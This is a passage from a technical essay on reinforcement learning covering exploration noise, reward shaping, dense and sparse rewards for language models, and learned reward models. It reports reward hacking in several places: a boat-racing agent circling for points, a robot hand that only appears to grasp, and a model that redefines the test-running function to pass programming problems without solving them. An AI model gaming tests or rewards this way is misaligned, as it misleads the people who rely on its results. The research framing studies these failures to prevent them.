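From these arguments, Wang and colleagues infer that chaotic tasks have an optimal noise level. They state this as a remark, without a proof or formula. They reason partly that more noise makes training more random, but too little noise does too. Suh and colleagues' upper bound on the variance of a score-based gradient estimate grows as $1/\sigma^2$, and *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) cites earlier work that found lower bounds of the same order.

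### The hopper and the quadrotor

Wang and colleagues tested four noise levels (0.005, 0.05, 0.5 and 5) on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that had to learn to stand. The policy was a small network with 16 hidden units, and the reward penalised any deviation from a balanced standing position. They trained the policy for 100 rounds of 32 attempts, with five random seeds at each noise level. Training was good and stable only at 0.05 and 0.5. In the simulations they show, the hopper stood up after training with noise of 0.05 but not with 0.005. The noiseless landscape looked fractal around the untrained policy, with detail at every scale, but was smooth around the policy trained with noise of 0.05.

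The results fit the theory, but training at 0.005 may have failed because the landscape was too rough or because the gradient estimates were too noisy. Suh and colleagues' upper bound on the variance of those estimates is 100 times higher at 0.005 than at 0.05. Using many more attempts per update could show which explanation is right, because it would reduce the noise in the estimates without changing the roughness of the landscape.

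The quadrotor experiment tests the opposite risk, that noise can erase the optimum. A quadrotor moving in a vertical plane has to hover using two motors. If their forces differ, it tilts and can flip over. Wang and colleagues started training from the optimal policy, which they had calculated with LQR, a standard control method, and used noise of width 0.1. Performance collapsed after one round of training and did not recover in the 50 rounds they ran. Their plot of the landscape has a narrow spike at the optimal policy. They conclude that averaging had filtered out the spike, so the gradient led away from it.

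There is reason to be cautious about that conclusion. The 2026 paper on REINFORCE cites a proof by Fazel and colleagues that policy-gradient learning with fixed Gaussian noise still reaches the best policy when the system responds linearly and has quadratic costs. A quadrotor close to hovering is nearly such a system, so noise alone should hardly move its optimum.

Wang and colleagues also normalised all their gradients. If this means rescaling them to a fixed length, training would move away from any optimum, whether or not the landscape was smoothed. The true gradient at an optimum is zero, so the estimate from 16 attempts is only sampling error, and rescaling turns it into a full step in a random direction.

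Another possible explanation for the spike is that the time step is too long for the controller. With the listed controller and a time step of 0.1 seconds, the quadrotor overcorrects. Under the simplest integration rule, a small tilt changes direction and grows by about 23% at every step, so the quadrotor can hover only if nothing disturbs it. The 0.1 may be a misprint, but if the time step does cause the spike, a policy that survives noise would be better for a real quadrotor. Wang and colleagues report no other noise level for this task, so the experiment doesn't show whether less noise would have kept the policy near the optimum.

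They had more success with a double pendulum. Starting near a policy that could balance it, training found one that did within 50 rounds.

### Walking along a cliff

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (1998) has a small example in which the loss from exploration noise is easy to calculate. An agent walks on a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The ten squares between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move, and stepping off the cliff loses it 100 points and sends it back to the start. While learning, it takes the move it estimates is best 90% of the time and picks one of the four moves at random the other 10%. Like Gaussian noise, this randomness makes the agent's score an average over neighbouring actions.

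Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms that learn a value for every move in every square. They differ in how they value the square where a move ends:

- *SARSA* uses the value of the next move the agent actually makes, including random ones. Its values therefore describe the noisy policy.
- *Q-learning* uses the value of the best next move, as if the agent would never act at random again.

On a square beside the cliff, the agent steps off by accident 2.5% of the time and so loses an average of 2.5 points per move, more than the penalty for the move itself. SARSA includes this loss in its value estimates and learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning leaves it out and learns the shortest path, along the edge, so it keeps falling off during training and earns less than SARSA.

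The table gives the approximate expected score for three paths, assuming that the agent returns to its chosen row after a slip.

| Path | No noise | 10% random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | −52 |
| One row further up | −15 | −21 |
| Along the top row | −17 | −22 |

If the engineer switches the noise off at deployment and the agent then moves exactly as intended, Q-learning's edge path is better. It scores −13 and SARSA's top-row path scores −17, so optimising the noisy score loses 4 points. If the noise stays on, SARSA's path is better, and following the edge loses about 30 points. The same is true if the randomness comes from the world, such as ice on the path, because the engineer can't switch that off.

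SARSA can also learn the edge path if the engineer gradually reduces the noise far enough. The edge path has the better expected score only when less than about 0.8% of moves are random.

### Choosing the noise and switching it off

For continuous actions, Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, limit what an engineer can lose by training with noise and deploying without it. Suppose a change to the intended action at step $t$ changes the total reward by at most $L_t$ times the size of the change, and let $L$ be the sum of the $L_t$ over all steps. The best policy for noisy actions then loses at most

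$$2L\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$$

when the noise is off, where $n$ is the number of values in an action. They also construct a task where the loss is at least $0.28L\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$, so no general limit can be much better than this one. For parameter noise, the limit is the earlier $2\sigma L\sqrt{d}$. The number of parameters $d$ is usually far larger than $n$, but $L$ has a different meaning there, so the two limits are hard to compare directly.

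Keeping the loss from switching off the noise small requires a small $\sigma$, which slows learning. With $\sigma$ fixed, halving the acceptable error takes about 8 times as many attempts, and the loss remains. If the engineer shrinks $\sigma$ in proportion to the error, the loss goes to zero with the error, but halving the error takes about 32 times as many attempts on a smooth task and 128 times as many under weaker assumptions. These figures are upper limits and rely on *weak gradient domination*, a condition which ensures that no local optimum is much worse than the best policy. A landscape with a minor peak far below the best one doesn't satisfy this condition, so the guarantees don't contradict the warnings about rough landscapes.

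*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) tested the effect of removing the noise after training, using a simulated swimmer that had to move well while keeping a cost below a limit. Training with an intermediate noise level gave the best noiseless policy. Adding fresh noise at every step made training more erratic than applying one perturbation per attempt, but the single perturbation could disrupt learning if it was too large.

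Fixed noise forces an engineer who wants a precise final policy to start with very little exploration. Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods with Dynamic Stochasticity*, therefore analyse a staged schedule. Phase $p$, counting from 0, uses noise of width

$$\sigma_p = \sigma_{\max}(p+1)^{-y}$$

where $y > 0$ sets how fast the noise falls. With $y = 1$, the width drops to a half, a third and a quarter of its starting value. Under gradient domination, the method reaches the best noiseless policy, and halving the error again takes about 32 times as many attempts. They also study the common practice of learning $\sigma$ along with the policy. Halving the error then takes only about 8 times as many attempts, but the guarantee covers only the best *noisy* policy, even though it needs stronger assumptions. An engineer who plans to deploy without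 noise therefore has more assurance from a schedule fixed in advance.

Engineers already use such schedules. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods in the Uncertain Volatility Model* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a financial model where the size of price swings is uncertain, and reduces the noise along an S-shaped curve. Exploration dominates early on, and by the end the policy is almost the same as the noiseless one that the researchers deploy.

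*Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration* (2026) varies the noise within a single attempt. The algorithm first runs the policy without noise and uses the simulator's slopes to measure how strongly each action affects the total reward. To focus exploration where it can change the outcome most, it then adds the most noise at those steps in a second run and updates the policy from that run. But the loss from switching noise off depends on the product of noise and sensitivity at each step, so the method also smooths most heavily where an averaged score is least faithful to the written objective. Because the measurement relies on slopes, it can also miss a cliff in the reward.

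## Reward for partial progress

Exploration noise helps only if some noisy attempts earn more reward than others, which rarely happens when a robot is rewarded only for standing up. Designers therefore usually reward progress too, as He and colleagues did with their six reward terms.

### Sparse and dense reward

A sparse reward is zero for almost everything the agent is likely to try, while a dense one also varies with partial progress. *Reward shaping* means adding feedback on progress to an existing reward. Sparseness depends partly on the agent, so the same reward can be sparse for an untrained agent but not for one that already succeeds in one attempt out of ten.

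Suppose a robot has to reach a door 50 metres away and receives a reward of 1 for getting there. A policy that covers 40 metres and a policy that covers 2 metres both score 0, so the optimiser does not favour the first. If the designer adds a reward of 0.01 for each metre gained, they score 0.40 and 0.02. The total reward now rises steadily as the robot approaches the door, and reaching it still adds 1.

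Averaging also puts a slope around a spike, but it calculates that slope from the values of the written objective, which is why a limit such as $2\delta L$ exists. With partial credit, the designer invents the slope, which need not be related to the original function. The designer could just as easily have given a reward of 0.01 for each metre *away* from the door. No general theorem limits the smoothing gap in that case, because the gap depends on the slope the designer chooses.

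A reward for partial progress can be wrong even if it looks sensible. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) discusses agents with two levels, where the upper level picks a nearby target and the lower level earns reward for reducing its straight-line distance to that target. There is rarely a straight path, so this distance is a poor measure of progress. If a wall stands between a robot and a door, the robot may have to start by moving away from the door, and the reward penalises it for doing so. Zhang records which states the agent has moved between and learns a measure of distance from those connections. In simulated mazes, this improved two existing methods that had relied on straight-line distance.

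### A loop that pays better than arriving

A progress reward can also change which policy is best. Suppose the written objective gives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal, which ends the task, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma = 0.99$. To help the agent find the goal, the designer adds 1 for each step towards it and 0 for each step away.

An agent that steps forward, back, forward, back for ever collects 1 on every second step:

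$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 50.25$$

An agent that starts five steps away and walks straight to the goal collects about 4.90 for the steps and 9.61 for arriving, or 14.51 in total. Starting farther away earns more for the steps, but once the agent is one step from the goal, arriving is worth 11, whereas stepping back and forth is worth about 49.75. The best policy under the new reward is therefore to walk up to the goal and never enter it.

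A prize above 48.75 would fix this example, but the threshold depends on the discount and rises to about 499 when $\gamma = 0.999$. Subtracting 1 for each step away from the goal works better, since the loop is then worth only about 0.50. The next method makes this idea exact.

### Shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that cannot create such a loop. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for every state $s$ that expresses how promising the state looks. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

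$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains credit when it enters a promising state and pays the credit back when it leaves. To see what this adds up to, take an attempt that passes through the states $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_{T+1}$ and sum the extra rewards with their discounts:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

Every state between the first and the last appears twice. For example, step 1 adds $\gamma\Phi(s_2)$ and step 2 subtracts it. Mathematicians call such a sum *telescoping* because all but the first and last terms cancel.

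If the attempt goes on for ever, $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_{T+1})$ shrinks to zero. What remains is $-\Phi(s_1)$, which depends only on where the agent started. This holds for every possible attempt, so it also holds on average when the world or the policy is random. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, then

$$J_{\text{shaped}}(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_1)]$$

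The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's score by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a similar result for agents with an entropy bonus. Shaping shifts the value of every action in a given state equally, so the agent's preferences among them don't change.

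In the loop example, let $\Phi$ be minus the number of steps to the goal. An agent five steps away now earns 1.04 for stepping forward and then −0.95 for stepping back. The table compares this reward with the earlier ones, for an agent that starts five steps from the goal.

| Reward | Walk to the goal | Step back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for arriving | 9.61 | 0 |
| The same, plus 1 per step towards | 14.51 | 50.25 |
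| The same, plus 1 towards and −1 away | 14.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 for arriving, plus $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ | 14.61 | 5.00 |

In the last row, both policies score exactly 5 more than in the first. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common statement that a cycle produces no shaping reward. A single round trip here earns about 0.10, but the trips add up to the same 5 that the agent would have received for walking straight to the goal, so looping gives it no advantage.

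Tasks that end need one more condition. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gives the theorem for tasks that never end and for tasks with an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave. If an attempt stops after $T$ steps, the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_{T+1})$ may differ between policies. For example, a robot that ends its attempt by falling over next to the goal could keep the credit for having come close. Setting $\Phi$ to zero in every final state prevents this, because the last step then cancels all the credit.

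Ng and colleagues also proved that any other way of adding reward for moves between states can make a worse policy the best one in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. Suppose the extra reward favours one of two equally long routes between the same two states. In a task where the written objective favours the other route by a smaller amount, the agent will take the wrong one.

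### What the guarantee leaves out

If shaping adds the same constant to every policy's expected reward, it raises or lowers the whole landscape without changing its shape, so flat regions stay flat. The theorem therefore implies that this kind of shaping does not help an evolution strategy, which uses only the total reward of each attempt.

The algorithms that benefit from shaping are those that learn from single steps, such as SARSA and Q-learning. When the reward is sparse, their value estimates carry no information until the agent reaches the goal by chance. Shaping gives them information from the first move. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that such a learner makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with $\Phi$ added to its value estimates, so the potential is the designer's first guess at how good each state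 is.

A bad guess can slow learning, since the agent has to unlearn it. In the wall example, if $\Phi$ is minus the straight-line distance to the door, the agent will overrate the spot just behind the wall and keep going there until it has enough experience to correct the estimate. Ng's form of shaping guarantees only that staying there is not the best policy in the long run.

Even a $\Phi$ that measures distance correctly can reward moves away from the goal, which can mislead an agent early in learning. In the loop example, a step away from the goal earns $0.01n - 0.99$ when the agent is $n$ steps from it, which is positive beyond 99 steps. A step forward earns more, but the agent can't learn this until it has tried one. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that how well shaping works depends on the agent's initial value estimates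 and the task's own rewards, and that adding a suitable constant to $\Phi$ can help without changing how it ranks states. The paper also proves that continuous potentials cannot always give good and bad moves the correct sign.

Some researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to rewards that aren't in Ng's form. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way in 2015 to convert any progress reward into a potential-based one, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy. Behboudian's group instead reduces the shaping during training until none is left. This resembles graduated optimisation and has the same weakness, because the agent ends up optimising the written objective but may by then be close to an inferior local optimum.

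Ng's form of shaping also doesn't correct errors in the written objective. It preserves the ranking of policies even when the designers want a different one, so the specification gap stays the same.

### A bicycle and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used a version of SARSA to teach a simulated rider to balance on a bicycle and ride to a goal. In early experiments they rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, collecting reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

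The smoothing gap caused this failure. The researchers wanted the rider to reach the goal, and a policy that maximised that underlying objective would have done so, but the reward for progress gave a higher return for circling. Ng and colleagues attribute well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack the potential-based form, and they give methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals. With a potential based on distance, the rider would have lost as much reward moving away from the goal as it gained moving towards it.

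*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the other case. An agent was trained on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets just after they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and it didn't need to finish the race.

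OpenAI trained the agent on the game's score, so the score was the written objective, and the agent maximised it very well. The fault was a specification gap between scoring points and racing, and potential-based shaping would have left circling just as rewarding as before. DeepMind (2020) instead describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which would make this another smoothing gap. That description would fit if the written objective had been to finish the race quickly and the points had been extra.

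We can test both cases by asking what a perfect optimiser would do without the added reward. It would ride the bicycle to its goal but still drive the boat in circles.

### Partial credit for language models

GRPO, a common method for training language models, samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and makes the responses with above-average scores more probable. If each response gets a single score at the end, potential-based shaping would add the same constant to every score in the group, and the constant would cancel out when the scores are compared with their average. Designers who want partial credit to affect training in this setting therefore have to use a form that Ng's theorem doesn't cover.

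Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, began with a deliberately simple task. A model had to produce one particular film quotation, 68 characters long. The sparse reward paid only for the exact text, with a deduction for rambling. The dense reward was

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{D}{n}\right)$$

where $D$ is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the response into the quotation, and $n$ is the length of the longer of the two.

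Their second experiment used a problem from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. The task was to count the pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The equation describes two straight lines, which contain 67 and 51 such pairs. Both lines pass through (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The sparse reward was 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise. For the dense reward, a second language model checked five steps of the solution and awarded 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 for them. An answer of 118, which counts (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6, and the correct answer earned 1.

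The weights rise because equal ones could create a local optimum. With 0.15 for every step, a model that completes three steps and stops earns 0.45. If a failed attempt to go further earned nothing, continuing would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 45%. With the rising weights, three steps earn 0.20, so the threshold falls to 20%. Clay and colleagues also subtracted 0.3 from responses that kept repeating steps without reaching the right answer, because models trained on partial credit often repeat early steps that reliably earn reward.

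*ACE-SQL* (Chen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) studies a more practical problem, translating questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One model, Qwen3-8B, acts as both the *retriever*, which picks the database columns the question requires, and the *generator*, which writes a query using only those columns. The generator earns reward if its query returns the right result. During training, the system records which sets of columns have led to correct queries.

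The sparse reward pays the retriever only if it picks exactly the set that has succeeded most often. The dense version is

$$\text{coverage} - 0.5 \times \text{noise}$$

Coverage is the largest fraction of any one successful set's columns that the selection includes. Noise is the fraction of selected columns that appear in no successful set.

The table shows the percentage of correct outputs. For the retriever, a separate, fixed model wrote the queries, so the score reflects only the choice of columns.

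| Task and model | Before | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 48.8 |
| Quotation, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.0 |
| Quotation, Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.92 | 10.2 | 92.2 |
| AIME problem, same model first trained on the solution | 26.6 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Database queries, retriever | 61.5 | 64.2 | 62.3 |
| Database queries, full pipeline | 63.6 | 65.3 | 62.1 |

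Dense reward made a very large difference on the AIME problem, but it improved the retriever less than sparse reward did (0.8 points against 2.7), and it lowered the full pipeline's score by 1.5 points. The test set for database queries has 1,534 questions, so 1.5 points is about 23 questions. Chen and colleagues give one score for each setting, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs.

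In a third comparison, the kind of reward made little difference to hacking. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a model on programming problems where it could redefine the function that runs the tests and so pass without solving the problem. The model received the sparse reward only if it passed every test, while the dense reward was proportional to the number passed. Hacking became dominant slightly later with the dense reward, but the delay was not statistically significant, and by the end of training the difference in hacking was negligible.

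Wong and colleagues attribute the small delay to how the algorithm compares responses. The model found its first hack about as early as before. But when honest attempts earn partial marks, the group's average is higher, so a hack with full marks exceeds it by less and spreads more slowly.

### Why the results differ

Partial credit helps most when the sparse reward is nearly always zero. In a group of eight responses, a model that succeeds 0.48% of the time has about a 4% chance of producing even one success, so almost every group gives the optimiser nothing to compare. With a success rate of 26.6%, the chance is about 92%. This fits the two AIME rows, where dense reward was decisive for the ordinary model and made almost no difference for the one that had already seen the solution.

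Chen and colleagues' model already had many successes to learn from, so its reward landscape was far from flat. They had first trained it on examples in both roles, then kept only questions that the generator had answered correctly in 2 to 14 of 16 attempts. The retriever's target was also a set of columns that the model itself had used successfully. A reward for partial progress therefore had little to add, and its errors could do more harm.

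The starting rate isn't the only factor, though. On the quotation task, Qwen2-7B began at 3.5% and reached 99.9% with sparse reward alone, after a flat stretch of about 40 training steps. The ordinary AIME model began at 3.9% but stalled at about 10%. One possible reason is that every success on the quotation task is the same string, so each one reinforces the same choices, whereas successful solutions to a mathematics problem can differ a lot.

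A reward can be dense in form and still leave a model on a flat part of the landscape, as happened with Qwen3-8B. The model never produced the quotation, before or after training, with either reward. Clay and colleagues attribute this to its starting rate of zero, but a dense reward should help in exactly that situation. Long responses may have contributed. A 1,000-character response needs at least 932 deletions, so it can't score above 0.068, and small improvements would barely change its score.

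The results also depend on what earns the highest dense score. On the AIME problem, only the correct answer could earn more than 0.6. The database reward was much looser. Suppose the model has answered a question correctly using columns A, B and C, and also using A, D and E. Choosing only A and B scores 2/3, although neither successful query could run on those two columns. Choosing all five selects more columns than either query needs, but it scores 1, the same as a perfect selection, because it contains both sets and nothing else. The sparse reward gives 0 in both cases. Chen and colleagues suspect that the dense reward led the retriever to settle on plausible but incomplete selections.

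They also suggest a cause unrelated to the top of the landscape. The retriever and the generator share all their parameters, but the generator's reward remained sparse. A dense reward varies between responses more often, so it produces larger and more frequent updates. For much of training, the retriever's gradient was about twice as large as the generator's, which could have pulled the shared parameters away from writing good queries. This would explain why the full pipeline got worse while the retriever improved slightly. But they report the ratio only for the dense reward, so it is hard to say how much of the decline this imbalance explains.

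Partial credit can also weaken the incentive to finish when a response is nearly correct. A response with one wrong letter in the film quotation scores about 0.985 under the dense reward and 0 under the sparse one. When Clay and colleagues started from a model that already knew the quotation, dense reward led to fewer exact matches than sparse reward. In another run, they first trained a model to avoid the correct AIME answer. Dense reward then raised its average score to about 0.6 while its success rate stayed at zero. They take this as evidence that the model relearned the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is also the most that a wrong answer can earn, so the model seems to have earned all the available partial credit and then stopped improving.

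The success on the AIME problem therefore depended on carefully designed partial rewards. Clay and colleagues knew the solution, the likely wrong answer and the places where a model might stop early, and they trained and tested on that one problem. Few designers know this much about the tasks they want a model to learn. In the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write that the main drawback of dense reward is that accurate rewards for each step require expertise and careful annotation, and every added term gives the model something new to exploit. They consider sparse rewards harder to hack for that reason.

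The programming comparison shows a limit of that argument. A model that replaced the tests earned full marks under both rewards. Changing the partial credit for honest attempts does not lower the score for replacing the tests, so neither reward could close this gap in the specification.

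## Learned reward models as smooth stand-ins for human judgement

A designer can give partial credit only if they can write down what progress looks like. Nobody can do this reliably for a helpful answer or a good summary, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers collect such comparisons, use them to fit a *reward model* that scores responses, and then train a language model to write responses with high scores.

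### From comparisons to scores

The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output for the score. Developers assume that the chance of a labeller preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

A difference of 1 means a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts $r$ until these probabilities fit the labellers' choices as well as possible.

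Each comparison records only which response the rater preferred, but the fitted reward model gives a graded score to any text, including text nobody has compared. The model tends to give similar scores to responses with similar features, so a response that falls between two labelled ones usually gets a score between theirs.

The nearest equivalent to a formula for the original objective here is the verdict that the labellers would give on any pair if asked, so we can treat those verdicts as the written objective. The smoothing gap is then the difference between the reward model and the verdicts, and the specification gap is the difference between the verdicts and what the developers want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example of the specification gap in which a robot hand learned from human feedback only to *appear* to grasp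 a ball. A reward model that predicted the labellers' verdicts perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour.

Answer length illustrates the smoothing gap. Suppose longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is always better. Let $x$ be the length in hundreds of words and the true quality be $6x - x^2$, which peaks at 300 words. The labellers have compared only answers of up to 200 words, and the reward model has learned the straight line $4x$. Within that range it ranks every pair correctly, and its error never exceeds 1. At 1,000 words it scores the answer 40, but the true quality is −40.

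A straight line is as smooth as a function can be, but smoothness only limits how fast the error can grow beyond the labelled examples, so the error can still be large by 1,000 words.

### Correct ranking and sufficient slope

A reward model can also rank responses correctly everywhere and still be hard to climb. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, distinguish two properties. *Accuracy* is the fraction of response pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the ground truth. *Reward variance* measures how far apart it scores the responses that the policy $\pi$ is likely to produce:

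$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi}\left[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\right]$$

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, while the variance of the reward depends only on how far apart the scores are. A sparse reward has low variance when the policy is weak. For example, if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the policy succeeds 0.48% of the time, the variance is about 0.005.

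Razin and colleagues prove that low variance makes learning slow. If $V$ is the average variance over the training prompts at the start, then the time needed to raise the expected reward by a chosen amount is at least

$$\frac{C}{V^{1/3}}$$

so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. The limit applies to the ground truth reward as well as to the reward model's own score. $C$ depends on the chosen gain, the maximum response length, the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. Earlier work had shown that the gradient nearly vanishes when the variance is low. The new step is a proof that the higher derivatives nearly vanish too, so the policy can't quickly move to steeper ground. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

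The paper's next theorem compares a perfectly accurate reward model with one that is almost completely inaccurate. A small example shows how a policy can learn faster from the worse model. Suppose the policy produces responses A, B, C and D with equal probability, and their true order from best to worst is A, B, C, D. One reward model ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.003, 0.002, 0.001 and 0. Another scores them 1, −0.02, −0.01 and 0. It puts A first but reverses the other three, so it ranks only three of the six pairs correctly. If the policy has a separate adjustable number for each response, the gradient for A is its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. This gradient is 0.000375 with the accurate model and about 0.189 with the inaccurate one, so the initial push towards A is about 500 times stronger with the inaccurate model.

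The same construction has an accuracy of at most $2/N$ when there are $N$ possible responses. Razin and colleagues prove that training with it can still reach the desired gain in a time roughly inversely proportional to the good response's initial probability, whereas for any length of time, there is a perfectly accurate model that takes longer. The theorem covers policies with a separate number for each response, which real language models don't have. It also doesn't apply to *best-of-n sampling*, where the policy generates $n$ responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The choice depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, so a perfectly accurate model is always optimal.

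### The experiments with reward models

To test this on real networks, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the ground truth in place of people. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of training prompts whose responses came from the policy itself, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, rather than from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying the ground truth's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt but leaves almost no signal on that half. They then rescaled all the reward models to a common range.

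| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth, partly compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

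Training on the compressed model raised the ground truth reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models. For roughly the first pass through the prompts, one of the learned models worked better than training on the ground truth directly. With longer training, the gains from learned models levelled off sooner than those from the ground truth, and the ground truth reward sometimes fell.

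After half a pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward model's own score and at 0.83 with the gain in ground truth reward, but these figures come from only six reward models. In four variants of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation with the ground truth gain was between 0.26 and 0.41. So variance is a good guide to how fast a policy raises the reward model's score, but a weaker guide to how much ground truth reward improves. An average of variance and accuracy correlated better with the ground truth gain, at 0.94 in the main experiment and between 0.29 and 0.89 in the variants.

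The compressed model's poor result may also depend on the training algorithm. Razin and colleagues ran this comparison only with RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other responses to the same prompt but does not rescale the result. GRPO usually divides each prompt's scores by their spread, which would undo the compression.

They then trained six policies with four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the gain in ground truth reward. The numbers in brackets are the reward models' scores on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test.

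| Policy | GRM-Llama-3B (90.9) | GRM-Gemma-2B (88.4) | RM-Tulu-8B (74.5) | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

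The best reward model depends on the policy, as another of the paper's theorems predicts. A model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses may give nearly equal scores to another policy's. High variance alone isn't enough. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but its low accuracy kept the real gains small.

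The evidence against accuracy tests is weaker than one might expect from the theorems. For all three larger policies, the reward model with the best RewardBench score also gave the largest gain. When Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment for Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO, RM-Tulu-8B no longer gave the largest gain, and all four gains were within 0.016 of one another.

### Failing by generalisation

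An accurate reward model can stop being accurate once a policy optimises it. One explanation is that proxies fail because they generalise badly, and that being approximate does little harm. Suppose a proxy $\hat r$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the intended goal $u$ for every possible response. The proxy's best response is then at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the true best, by the same three steps that gave the $2\delta L$ limit for averaging. If scores run from 0 to 10 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, fully optimising the proxy instead of the goal lowers the true score by at most 0.2.

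Real reward models don't come with a limit of this kind. Developers check them on a sample of familiar responses, so at best they know that the *average* error is some small $\varepsilon$ when responses come from an initial policy $\pi_0$. If training makes no response more than $c$ times as probable as before, the average error under the new policy can be up to $c\varepsilon$. But if training turns a one-in-a-billion response into the policy's usual answer, $c$ is near a billion and this limit is too large to be useful.

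Averaging over nearby points introduces an error of at most $2\delta L$, where the engineer chooses $\delta$. This limit applies at every point of the landscape, so an optimiser can't exceed it by moving. For a reward model, the counterpart of $\delta$ is the distance $D$ to the nearest labelled example, which the optimiser can increase by producing responses less like the labelled ones. If neither the reward model nor the true quality has a slope above $L$, the error can grow by up to $2LD$ over that distance.

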